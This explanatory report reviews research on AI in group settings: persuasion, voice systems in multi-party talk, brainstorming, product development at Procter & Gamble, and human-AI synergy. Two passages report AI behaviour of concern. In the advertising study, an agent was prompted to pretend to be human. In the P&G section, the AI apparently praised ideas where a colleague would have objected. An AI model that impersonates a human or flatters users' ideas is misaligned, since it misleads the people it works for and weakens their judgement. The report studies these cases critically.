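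Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies made much more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

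In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

Most of this had worn off by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, five to ten months after the policy chats. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect on a new donation.

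An AI on a stage would not necessarily beat a champion debater by the same margin. An AI speaking to 300 people can't tailor its case to each person's objections, as it can in a private chat. A 294-word reply also takes around two minutes to say aloud, listeners can't skim it, and formal debates give both sides equal time. The slowed-down AI, which tied with the coached debaters, is therefore the better guide to how an AI would perform on stage. That level of performance would still make it an excellent panelist.

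The 2019 San Francisco debate is another reason for caution. In the text chats, people who saw more claims tended to be more persuaded, but the debate audience said it had learned more from the machine and then moved towards the human's side. One debate with a lopsided starting vote can't overturn a large experiment. Still, nobody has shown that the link between information and persuasion in private text also holds in public speech.

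The findings on accuracy probably matter more for panels. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false, so an audience's approval is poor evidence that an AI speaker was right. But a panel, unlike the chats, includes other people who can object to false claims.

### Following a conversation between several people

Many newer voice systems, including OpenAI's GPT-Live, are full-duplex, meaning they listen while they speak. According to Marketing-Interactive, GPT-Live can say "mhmm" while a user talks, wait through a pause, and pass hard questions to the stronger GPT-5.5 in the background. With several people in the room, a system also has to work out who is speaking, whom they are addressing and whether to speak.

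*Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available speech systems on 2,000 scripted scenes. In each scene, three or four synthetic voices talked with an assistant called Aria present. One request per scene was meant for Aria, and the systems heard it both with Aria's name and in a version where only the context showed who was being addressed. They received only the audio, without a transcript or speaker labels.

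MiniCPM-o 4.5, the best system overall, began a reply within five seconds to 95% of the requests that named Aria and stayed quiet 93% of the times it should have. When it spoke, its answers were right only 45% of the time. If a person answered the question while it was still talking, it stopped promptly and stayed silent 56% of the time. Other systems did much worse. PersonaPlex, for example, stayed quiet in only 4% of the places that called for silence.

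Leaving out Aria's name made no clear difference to how often any of the eight systems replied. They may have understood the context or ignored the name. MiniCPM-o spoke after only 4% of the requests aimed at other people or devices, which is encouraging. But the test left up to five seconds for a reply to Aria's request, so a system that only reacts to long pauses could look attentive if the gaps elsewhere were shorter.

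In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) played monologues to speech systems, changing only one sentence between versions. MiniCPM-o almost never spoke while the speaker kept going, even after a direct question, but it spoke 98% of the time after 1.5 seconds of silence.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the systems would speak up for a good reason. They rarely did so in response to false claims or imminent dangers, and telling two of the systems to interrupt in such cases changed little. Even when the speaker stopped and gave those two systems ten seconds to reply, only 14% and 15% of their replies to a false claim challenged it, and only 4% and 7% of their replies to a danger contained a warning.

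AI systems can have trouble telling who is being addressed even when they don't have to process speech. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a written transcript with every speaker labelled, it replied to 95% of the requests that named Aria but only 30% of those that didn't. Neither study directly tested whether a system can tell voices apart, and neither included GPT-Live, so the best commercial systems may do better.

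Current systems no longer need anyone to type out the discussion or assemble the answers, as Charlie's operators did. If timing matters, a person still has to decide when the AI should speak and when it should drop a remark that somebody else has already made. On a panel, the moderator can do this by calling on the AI by name. Most working meetings have no moderator, so a participant has to interrupt the AI instead.

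## Brainstorming with an AI in the group

In brainstorming, a group produces many ideas before judging any of them. Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, published the best-known rules in 1953. They say that people should suggest as many ideas as they can, hold back criticism, welcome wild suggestions, and combine and improve each other's ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recounts later experiments showing that people produce fewer ideas together than alone, contrary to what Osborn believed.

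The usual test compares, say, four people brainstorming together with four people working separately. Researchers combine the four separate lists and delete the duplicates. The combined list typically still has more ideas than the group's.

### What slows a group down

*Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono, 2025) lists three causes of productivity loss in group brainstorming, drawn from earlier research. Production blocking happens because only one person can talk at a time. In a 20-minute session, four people get five minutes each, and they can forget their own ideas while listening to others. Social inhibition means holding back because other people are present, often for fear of what they will think. Social loafing means making less effort because others will do the work.

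An AI that speaks aloud probably makes blocking worse, because people have one more speaker to wait for. In an early example, Charlie joined four people in a brainstorming workshop. If Charlie took an equal share of the speaking time, each person's share fell from a quarter to a fifth. Aptima credits Charlie with helping to "catalyze" the workshop, but it gives no count of ideas and describes no comparison session, so people who weren't there can't tell whether Charlie's contribution was worth the lost speaking time.

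Typing lets everyone contribute at once, which removes most of the wait for a turn to speak, and posting anonymously reduces the fear of judgement. A group can do both without an AI. An AI might help a little more by posting odd ideas early, so that a person's odd idea stands out less. The bigger worry is that people will loaf, because an AI never runs out of suggestions and nobody feels guilty about leaving the work to it.

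### An experiment with 23 groups

In *When AI Joins the Brainstorm* (2025), La Scala, Berney and colleagues studied 96 students in 23 groups at a Swiss university. The students were designing a digital product for a course, and each group had chosen its own problem. They had 15 minutes to type ideas of up to 200 characters on a shared board that hid their names, then five minutes to vote.

In some groups the board was live, so everyone saw each idea immediately. Other groups worked in rounds, writing for a while and then seeing all the ideas from earlier rounds. Some groups of each type also had an AI peer, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the problem and the ideas so far and had to write a new idea. In live groups it posted one idea after every three from the students, and in the others it posted two per round. The board labelled these ideas as AI-generated. Students could build on one another's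 ideas, but the AI could only add new ones.

The students wrote 426 relevant ideas and the AI wrote 156. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's ideas averaged 0.64 for originality and the students' 0.44. The table shows how adding the AI affected the students' own ideas, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores were spread). The brackets give the range that La Scala and colleagues consider 94% likely to contain the true effect.

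| How the group shared ideas | Change in number of ideas per student | Change in originality of students' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Live | −0.61 (−1.22 to −0.07) | −0.17 (−0.44 to 0.10) |
| In rounds | +0.16 (−0.37 to 0.67) | −0.24 (−0.51 to 0.01) |

Students in live groups wrote fewer ideas when the AI was there, which is the clearest result. La Scala and colleagues suspect a form of blocking, in which the AI's posts kept interrupting people's trains of thought. They also interpret the figures as showing that originality fell slightly in rounds, perhaps because of loafing, and did not change in live groups. But the two ranges for originality overlap almost completely, so the data give little reason to think the AI's effect on originality differed between the two formats.

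The AI's own ideas made up for some of the loss. With one AI idea for every three human ones, a live group whose students wrote a quarter fewer ideas would still have as many as before. A group that only wants a long list might therefore be no worse off.

Students in live groups without the AI wrote the most. Without the AI, working in rounds lowered output by 0.79 standard deviations, which is surprising because writing separately was supposed to help. This is probably because students who typed already didn't have to wait their turn, so rounds only added reading time. But students who worked in rounds built on one another's ideas more, with an average of 0.43 direct follow-ups per idea, compared with 0.13 in live groups.

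These results have some weaknesses. Each of the four conditions had its own classroom and facilitator, so an unusually lively room could be mistaken for an effect of the software. La Scala and colleagues analysed students individually because they had too few groups, although members of a group influence each other. The students could talk aloud, and some had already brainstormed about their problem. Students rated the system higher when it included the AI, but a group's enthusiasm for its AI is weak evidence that the AI helped it produce ideas.

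Kamada and colleagues found a larger drop when people called on the AI themselves. They had 24 people brainstorm in groups of three on Slack, a workplace chat program, about how to increase sales at a café or a cinema. In one session, the groups could call on an agent running GPT-4o mini, which gave three ideas each time. The groups wrote an average of 8.1 ideas of their own in 15 minutes with the agent and 17.4 without it. Human ideas made up about 40% of the total with the agent, which implies roughly 20 ideas in all, so the AI's ideas mostly replaced human ones. The human ideas were rated about the same with and without the agent.

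Every group worked without the AI first and with it second, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because in a third session, again with the AI, the same people wrote 4.3 ideas each, or about 13 per group. In a fourth session, they each worked alone with the AI and wrote 6.6 ideas. Three people working this way would produce about 20 human ideas before removing duplicates, so groups still seem to produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately, even with AI. With so few participants, that difference could be due to chance. The ideas from groups with the AI were more original than those from individuals with the AI, scoring 3.9 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale.

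### How to measure diversity

A long list is worth less if it repeats itself. To measure this, researchers have a program turn each idea into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that ideas with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of ideas *a* and *b*:

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The length of *a* is √(a₁² + a₂² + …). The result is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Negative values are possible but rare.

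Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, illustrate the idea with three products for students: a laptop riser, a book holder, and a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack. Their embeddings have 512 numbers each, but suppose that two are enough, one for comfortable reading and one for carrying things. The riser might get (5, 0), the book holder (4, 3) because it folds up, and the strap (0, 5). All three have a length of 5, so the similarities are:

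- riser and book holder: (5×4 + 0×3) ÷ 25 = 0.8
- book holder and strap: (4×0 + 3×5) ÷ 25 = 0.6
- riser and strap: (5×0 + 0×5) ÷ 25 = 0

The average is 0.47. Diversity is 1 minus the average, or 0.53. Replacing the strap with a tablet stand that has the same numbers as the riser would change the similarities to 0.8, 0.8 and 1 and lower diversity to 0.13.

The measure doesn't account for quality, so a list of unrelated nonsense would score very well. A uniform writing style could also make ideas look more alike than they are. Terwiesch and colleagues checked this by having a language model rephrase all the human and AI ideas in their study. At least 80% of the gap in diversity remained, so most of the gap came from the content.

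### Nine castles

The best-known evidence that AI narrows a pool of ideas comes from Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*. They re-analysed 2024 experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung, in which people did small creative tasks with ChatGPT, with a web search or unaided. Each person submitted one idea, and raters found the ideas made with ChatGPT more creative on average. The calculations behind that result seem solid, because Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the original code on the original data and got the same main results.

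Meincke and colleagues instead measured how similar the ideas were. Ideas made with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity*. When participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, only 6% of the ideas made with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those from unaided people. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Meincke attributes the similarity to many participants typing similar prompts, which led the model towards the same likely answers.

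But these people each worked alone with ChatGPT, which had no access to what it had suggested to the others. A shared agent can see the ideas on the board and avoid them, as the AI in La Scala and colleagues' experiment could. Repeated ideas, such as the nine castles, are therefore unlikely within one group but quite possible across separate groups.

Lee and Chung published a reply in 2025. Terwiesch and colleagues, who cite it, acknowledge that the original tasks, such as thinking of a gift, were everyday ones meant to measure individual creativity. Their own study used a business task. It compared ideas from various models with 200 ideas that MBA students had submitted in 2021 for products aimed at college students and costing up to $50.

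| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| MBA students | 0.773 |
| Mixture of four companies' models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, with randomly generated student personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 (February 2025) | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.585 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 0.495 |
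| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

The gap has narrowed since GPT-4, though not steadily. o3-mini did worse than much older models because it kept suggesting desk organisers. When Terwiesch and colleagues pooled ideas from four companies' models, they found no reliable difference in diversity between that pool and the students'. The newest model in the table is almost two years old, so current models may well have caught up with people on this measure.

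The last row supports the point about private conversations. GPT-4o produced much more varied ideas when it wrote many in one session than when it wrote each in a new session without seeing the others. When the researchers instead pushed for originality by having it make each idea bolder, twice, diversity fell to 0.575, and many of the products had a scent.

The extent of the harm from this loss of diversity is less clear. College-age consumers said they were more likely to buy GPT-4's products than the students', and 35 of the 40 top-rated ideas came from GPT-4, although each source had supplied 200. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the less people wanted to buy it. A company that needs one good product might therefore do better with GPT-4's less varied ideas.

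*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) is more favourable to unusual human ideas. It found that people working without AI still had ideas outside the range covered by 66 language models, and that the ideas furthest outside that range tended to be more original. The two papers' findings are compatible, since people may admire an original idea without wanting to pay for it. How much diversity a group should aim for therefore depends on whether it wants original ideas or ones that will sell.

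### Slowing the AI down

An AI can write a paragraph before a person has finished a sentence, which can be a problem in group discussions. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for group ethics sessions at KAIST, a South Korean university. Three students discussed the ethics of a new technology by text with three AI participants, while an AI facilitator ran the session. In pilot tests, people disliked it when the AI participants suddenly posted a lot of text, and they found the long messages tiring to read.

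Seo and colleagues added pauses before and after each AI message. They first based these on how fast people read (150 words a minute) and type in Korean (60 words a minute), but the testers found this too slow. The team then used the reading speed to calculate the typing delay too, which cut it from 30 seconds to 12 for a 30-word message. They also limited messages to 150 characters and split them at the full stops into shorter speech bubbles.

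How often the AI participants volunteered to speak mattered less. The team tried rates from 20% to 80% of the opportunities, and the testers found all of them acceptable. This may be because the facilitator gave the floor to one participant at a time for most of the discussion, so an AI that volunteered often still had to wait its turn.

The only evidence for the delays is the testers' comments, and nobody compared how well groups did with and without the delays. In La Scala and colleagues' live groups, the AI kept to the students' pace and wrote short messages, but the students still produced fewer ideas. A slower AI gives people time to read, but each message still distracts them from their own ideas.

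### Who should go first

None of these researchers directly compared all three orders: people first, AI first, and alternating. Much of the evidence also comes from people working alone with an AI.

Knowledge at Wharton reports that Meincke recommends starting with human ideas, so that a team has several directions before it brings in the AI. The table above gives this some support, since GPT-4o's ideas were more varied when students had supplied the problems. But they were even more varied with random personas, which suggests that the benefit comes from different starting points, whoever supplies them. The better reason for people to go first may be that they do some thinking before they can rely on an AI.

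For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) held ten workshops in which 54 people discussed the possible effects of two AI products. Participants used the AI assistant less while coming up with ideas than when grouping them or deciding what to do about them, and they preferred to start the interaction themselves. Govers and colleagues recommend that an AI offer only hints early on, and speak up unasked only when people are stuck. The section on AI facilitators discusses whether software can recognise when that happens.

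The case for letting the AI go first is that its ideas can be more original than people's, as they were in La Scala and colleagues' experiment, and that starting from nothing is hard. But people may then keep thinking along the AI's lines. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), some participants worked with a model's help for several rounds and then without it. Their ideas became less diverse over the rounds, while the ideas of people who never had help stayed about as diverse or became slightly more so. During the rounds with help, participants given strategies for thinking about the task wrote more similar ideas than those given no help, but participants given a list of ready-made ideas did not. Perhaps an AI that opens a session should offer example ideas and let the group decide how to approach the task.

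Alternating between solitary and group work has the best support from research on human groups. La Scala and colleagues cite several studies in which it led to more high-quality ideas. The closest test with an AI is their own use of rounds, in which the AI's presence did not noticeably reduce the number of human ideas. Students who worked in rounds with the AI wrote about as many ideas as those who worked live with it. Kamada and colleagues suggest going further, with separate phases in which people improve the AI's ideas and the AI improves theirs, but they have not tested this.

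A group that wants variety will probably do best to write privately first, read the AI's ideas in one batch, and then write again. But the order may matter less than the AI's knowledge of the subject. In Govers and colleagues' workshops, AI help improved the results for a chatbot companion but made little difference for a system that allocates donor kidneys, which takes specialist knowledge to assess. Results from students brainstorming about cafés are therefore an imperfect guide to professionals working in their own field, such as the Procter & Gamble staff in the next section.

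## Product development with AI at Procter and Gamble

In 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) spent a day working on new products, some of them with an AI. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Cybernetic Teammate* that one person with the AI did about as well as two people without it. The finding seems sound for this short task, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI can replace a colleague in a team that works together for months.

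*Organization Science* published the study in June 2026. In an earlier working paper with the same main title, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) counted 776 participants, leaving out 15 who had not finished the surveys. Both versions analyse 550 solutions and give the same main estimates. Four of the eleven authors worked for P&G, which also gave money to Harvard Business School's AI institute, but the team registered its main questions before collecting any data.

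### Four ways of working

New products at P&G usually begin with very small teams from research and development (R&D) and the commercial side. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair had one R&D specialist and one commercial specialist. Most partners didn't know each other. The pairs worked over Microsoft Teams, and one person shared a screen and submitted the solution.

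Participants worked on real problems from their own parts of the company, such as baby care and grooming. One problem was how to get consumers to try a type of product they had never used. Everyone came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. The AI was a chat tool running on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in July), and people who used it received an hour of training first.

Twenty-two graders, all business or engineering students or recent graduates, scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. Each proposal got about three scores. The table shows quality and emotions in standard deviations relative to people who worked alone without AI. The time figures come from the working paper.

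| | One person, no AI | Pair, no AI | One person with AI | Pair with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions | 154 | 115 | 155 | 126 |
| Quality | 0 | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Solutions in the top 10% | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Average length in words | 381 | 412 | 886 | 925 |
| Time spent | baseline | about the same | 16.4% less | 12.7% less |
| Change in positive emotions | 0 | +0.27 | +0.46 | +0.64 |
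| Change in negative emotions | 0 | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.24 |

Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored about 6% higher on the graders' quality scale, and both individuals and pairs with AI scored about 10% higher. All three gains are statistically significant.

Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, so the graders may simply have liked long, polished text. *The Cybernetic Teammate* offers some evidence against this. Among people without AI, longer proposals did not score higher, and adjusting for typing errors made little difference. The five short ideas that people started with were also better when they used AI. These checks are reassuring but not conclusive, because probably few people without AI wrote 900 words.

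### One person with AI against a pair

The significant results all compare another group with people who worked alone without AI. The headline finding, that one person with AI matched a pair without it, depends on a different comparison, for which the article reports no test. The estimate for the person with AI is 0.13 higher (+0.37 against +0.24), and the published standard errors imply a 95% range of about −0.09 to 0.35 for that gap. The person with AI may therefore have done clearly better than the pair or very slightly worse, but the pair is unlikely to have done much better, so "matched" is a fair description.

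By the same calculation, pairs with AI were only 0.02 ahead of individuals with AI, with a range of about −0.20 to 0.24. On average, working with a colleague had no detectable benefit for people who already had AI.

The comparison between pairs with and without AI is more relevant to a group that is thinking of adding one. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher, but a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time if AI made no difference (p = 0.24). The experiment showed a clear benefit from AI only for individuals.

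Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the AI's benefit to individuals came from help that pairs also received, and that the other 60% came from the AI substituting for a colleague. They get the 40% by dividing the AI's benefit to pairs (0.15) by its benefit to individuals (0.37), and they call the split indicative. Since the 0.15 could be zero or twice as large, the 40% could be anywhere from zero to about 80%.

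All of these scores are noisy because the graders often disagreed, with a correlation of only about 0.2 between their scores. Averaging three scores reduces the noise, but what remains makes real differences between groups harder to detect.

The best argument for keeping a human colleague when working with AI is the chance of an outstanding solution, which P&G cared about most. Pairs with AI reached the top 10% in 15.0% of cases, significantly more often than individuals without AI. Their lead over individuals with AI falls just short of significance (p = 0.06), and their lead over pairs without AI falls well short (p = 0.19). The counts are small, at 19 of 126 solutions from pairs with AI and 12 of 155 from individuals with AI.

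As in the brainstorming studies, a pair should also be compared with two people working separately. If each person with AI has a 7.7% chance of a top solution, the chance that at least one of two people succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.077)² = 14.8%

which is almost exactly what the pairs with AI achieved. P&G could apparently have had as many outstanding solutions by splitting up the pairs, although someone would then have had twice as many proposals to read.

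One person with AI also matched the quality of a pair without it in less than half the total working time. The person with AI spent 16.4% less time than a person alone without it, while a pair without AI took about as long as one person and so used twice the labour. This comparison excludes the hour of training, which took longer than the task. In the working paper, the typical time for someone alone without AI comes to about 25 minutes. The time results are not in the main text of the published article.

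### Technical and commercial solutions

The graders also rated how technical each solution was on a seven-point scale. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. For example, an engineer might redesign the cap of a product that people use incorrectly, while a marketer might rewrite the label. With AI, the difference between the two professions disappeared, and the more balanced solutions scored no worse.

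The findings for pairs are less clear. In their discussion, Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that pairs without AI produced more balanced solutions than individuals did. But in their results, they report that these pairs' solutions clustered at the technical and commercial ends, probably because one partner dominated, and that AI made the distribution more even. The evidence for two clusters is a bimodality coefficient of 0.564, compared with 0.482 for pairs with AI. A flat distribution would score 0.556, and only higher scores suggest two clusters, so the pairs without AI were just slightly above the threshold.

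AI also helped people who rarely work on new products. Those who worked alone with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than similar people without it. Pairs without AI made about the same gain when at least one partner regularly developed products.

The AI may have supplied the balance itself. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, and proposals written with AI were more alike than those written without it. A marketer who submits a sound technical plan written with AI may not have learned the technical knowledge behind it, which matters if the marketer later has to defend the plan to engineers.

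### How people felt

Participants rated their positive feelings (enthusiasm, energy and excitement) and negative feelings (anxiety, frustration and distress) before and after the task. Compared with people working alone without AI, all three other groups had a larger rise in positive feelings, but only the groups with AI had a significantly better change in negative feelings. Pairs with AI reported the largest rise in positive feelings, but their lead over individuals with AI could easily be due to chance.

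Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can provide some of the emotional benefit of a human teammate. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that participants had signed up for a programme to learn about generative AI, but half the conditions provided none until after the first task. Participants who had AI from the start may have been pleased to get what they came for, and the others may have been a little bored.

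People with AI were also less confident in their work. They were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their solutions to rank in the top 10%, even though these were better on average.

### From one day to a lasting team

The AI was a chat tool and not a participant in the group, despite the article's title. It never had to decide when to speak, and it had no tasks that others depended on. The experiment mostly compares people who have a good tool with people who don't.

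The human pairs were also unusual teams, mostly strangers who met online and worked together for a single day. Colleagues who have worked together for years know each other's strengths and can disagree more freely, so they might have been harder for a person with AI to match. A lasting team also has to test the product, fix what fails and persuade other departments to pay for it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that larger teams, or teams whose members share expertise, might respond differently.

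Other limits suggest that the experiment understates what AI can do. The participants had little practice with it, and GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026. If the experiment were repeated with a current model, one person with AI might well beat a pair outright. That result still wouldn't show what happens to a department after a year in which everyone works alone with an AI.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

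The P&G experiment also cannot show synergy, in which people and AI together beat the better of the two alone, because nobody graded the AI's own work. The researchers had GPT-4o solve the same problems without human help, but only measured how similar its solutions were to one another and to the participants' solutions. The graders could have scored the AI's solutions with little extra work. Given how much AI text people kept, the AI alone might have scored close to the people who used it.

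Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT looked for synergy across many studies in a 2024 meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate experiments. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), it covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They calculated synergy as

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of whichever was better alone) ÷ standard deviation

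with a small correction for sample size. The average was −0.23, so the combinations did worse than the better of the two. They still did much better than people alone, by 0.64.

MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports that in spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying bird pictures, people scored 81%, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments.

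The meta-analysis also found different results for decision and creation tasks. In decision tasks, where people choose among answers, for example when they diagnose a patient or forecast demand, combinations of humans and AI tended to do worse than the better of the two working alone. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, average synergy was positive and significantly higher than in decision tasks. Malone and his colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that suit AI. But only about 10% of the papers involved creation, and the higher average does not show that combinations reliably beat the better of the two.

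The P&G task involved both creating ideas and choosing among them. AI improved the five ideas that people created, but pairs without AI were better at picking their own best idea. They did so about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI and 20% for random picking. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspect that the AI tended to praise ideas where a colleague would have objected. People may also find it harder to judge ideas they did not fully work out themselves.

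### Updates and replies

In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all with generative AI. As of October 26, 2026, the collection held 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, somewhat more than the 0.37 for individuals at P&G. But they did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

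Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because most researchers, like those at P&G, had not measured how the AI performed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the exact figures may change, but it would take many errors to turn −0.35 into clear synergy.

In the update, AI performed much better than people on decisions and about as well as them on creation, and it helped people most where it outperformed them. Synergy was greater when people and AI did different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues no longer single out creation as the kind of task where synergy occurs. They treat these patterns as hypotheses to test, because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

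Under some conditions, people and AI can make better decisions together than either does alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than doctors or AI alone. People and AI made different kinds of mistakes, which partly cancelled out. This is a reason for groups to collect each person's answer and the AI's answer separately before combining them.

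Conversation may help as well. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. Chatting with GPT-4o raised people's scores by about 24 points, putting them ahead of the model. Chatting with Llama-3.1-8B raised them by 16 points, even though that model scored only 39% alone.

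Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which people received the AI's advice but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people did worse than they would have alone. Many experiments on decisions have used one-way advice, so some of the apparent weakness in their results may come from the lack of dialogue. The P&G staff did have a dialogue with the AI, and those who kept any of its text sent it almost 19 prompts on average.

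The most direct reply to the 2024 meta-analysis is *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025). It reexamined the same 74 studies and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. Average synergy was 0.12 in studies with this feedback and −0.17 in those without, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study had randomly varied the feedback, so another feature of those ten studies could explain the difference.

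If Berger and colleagues are right, members of a lasting team can learn when their AI is reliable, an advantage that a one-day experiment can't measure. They would need fairly quick feedback on whether they had been right to trust it, which a team forecasting weekly sales would get but a team inventing a new toothbrush might not get for years.

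## Advertising teams of people and AI agents

The AI at Procter & Gamble was a chat tool that never touched the employees' documents. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested an agent that could write and make images in a workspace it shared with its human partner. They randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with another person or with the agent, and the teams made 11,024 advertisements for a think tank's annual report. People with the agent made 50% more advertisements each than people in human pairs, and the advertisements did about as well on the social network X. Because nobody worked alone, the experiment doesn't show whether people made more advertisements with the agent than they would have by themselves.

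### A workspace for two

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They received $9 for a session that included 40 minutes of work, and two won $100 bonuses based on the number and quality of their advertisements.

Each team used a platform called Pairit, which the first version of the paper called MindMeld. The screen showed the advertisement on one side and a chat on the other. Each advertisement had an image, a headline, a short main text and a description. The partners could pick one of the think tank's images or have OpenAI's Dall-E 3 generate a new one. Both partners saw every change immediately, as in Google Docs, and when someone submitted an advertisement, the screen reset for the next one.

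The agent ran on GPT-4o. Every ten seconds, the software sent it the task, the current text, a screenshot of the image, the chat, the time elapsed and a record of its earlier actions. The agent then chose to wait, chat, edit the text, select an image or generate one. It could do everything its partner could except submit. Ju and Aral gave it questions to reflect on before acting, because it otherwise tended to send the same message repeatedly.

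The agent was instructed in its prompt to consult its partner before every action and to pretend to be human. Both instructions affect how to read the results. The pretence mostly failed, since 954 of the 1,010 people who worked with the agent and completed the survey afterwards had believed that their partner was an AI.

### Output per person and per team

People with the agent submitted an average of 5.8 advertisements, compared with 3.9 for each member of a human pair. Human pairs submitted more per team, at 7.6, but at these rates two workers who each had an agent would submit 11.6 in total.

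These figures changed a good deal between the first version of the paper, in March 2025, and the latest, in October 2026.

| | March 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,310 | 2,234 |
| Advertisements | 11,138 | 11,024 |
| Average per human pair | 5.95 | 7.62 |
| Average per person with the agent | 5.54 | 5.78 |
| Extra output per worker with the agent | 73% (60% in the abstract) | 50% |
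| Text rating with the agent, compared with human pairs | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Image rating with the agent, compared with human pairs | −0.13 | −0.14 |

In the first version, Ju and Aral described a person with an agent as nearly interchangeable with two people. In the latest version, a person with an agent made 24% fewer advertisements than a human pair, which doesn't support that description. The latest version also leaves out 76 people, all from the human-human condition. The first version counted 576 human teams but only 1,052 people in them, so about 100 of the "pairs" must have had one member. Removing most of these one-person teams probably accounts for some of the rise in the human average.

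The bigger problem is that the experiment didn't include people working alone, so it can't show whether the agent increased a person's output. Two people on Pairit shared one screen and could build only one advertisement at a time, which meant a second person could never have doubled the output. If someone working alone would have made 5.8 advertisements, the agent added nothing to the quantity, and the 50% difference came from humans having to share a screen with each other. If the same person would have made only four, the agent raised their output by almost half.

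### Better text and worse images

A separate group of 1,195 people rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. Those made with the agent scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 lower for images. Raters said they were about equally likely to click on either kind.

Teams with the agent may have scored higher on text partly because they left less of it blank. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and completion rates for the headline, main text and description were 15 to 17 percentage points higher with the agent than for human pairs. Ju and Aral reasonably use these rates to show that people with the agent had not simply submitted more unfinished work, but the rates don't show that the text was better written.

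Human pairs generated new images nearly twice as often per minute, so they had more to choose from. Ju and Aral suspect that GPT-4o was also poor at judging pictures. Their test of a related model, GPT-4o mini, is consistent with this, since its ratings of the same advertisements showed no difference in image quality between the two kinds of team, although people's ratings did. Newer models have long since surpassed both GPT-4o and Dall-E 3, so the image result is probably the least likely of the main findings to hold today.

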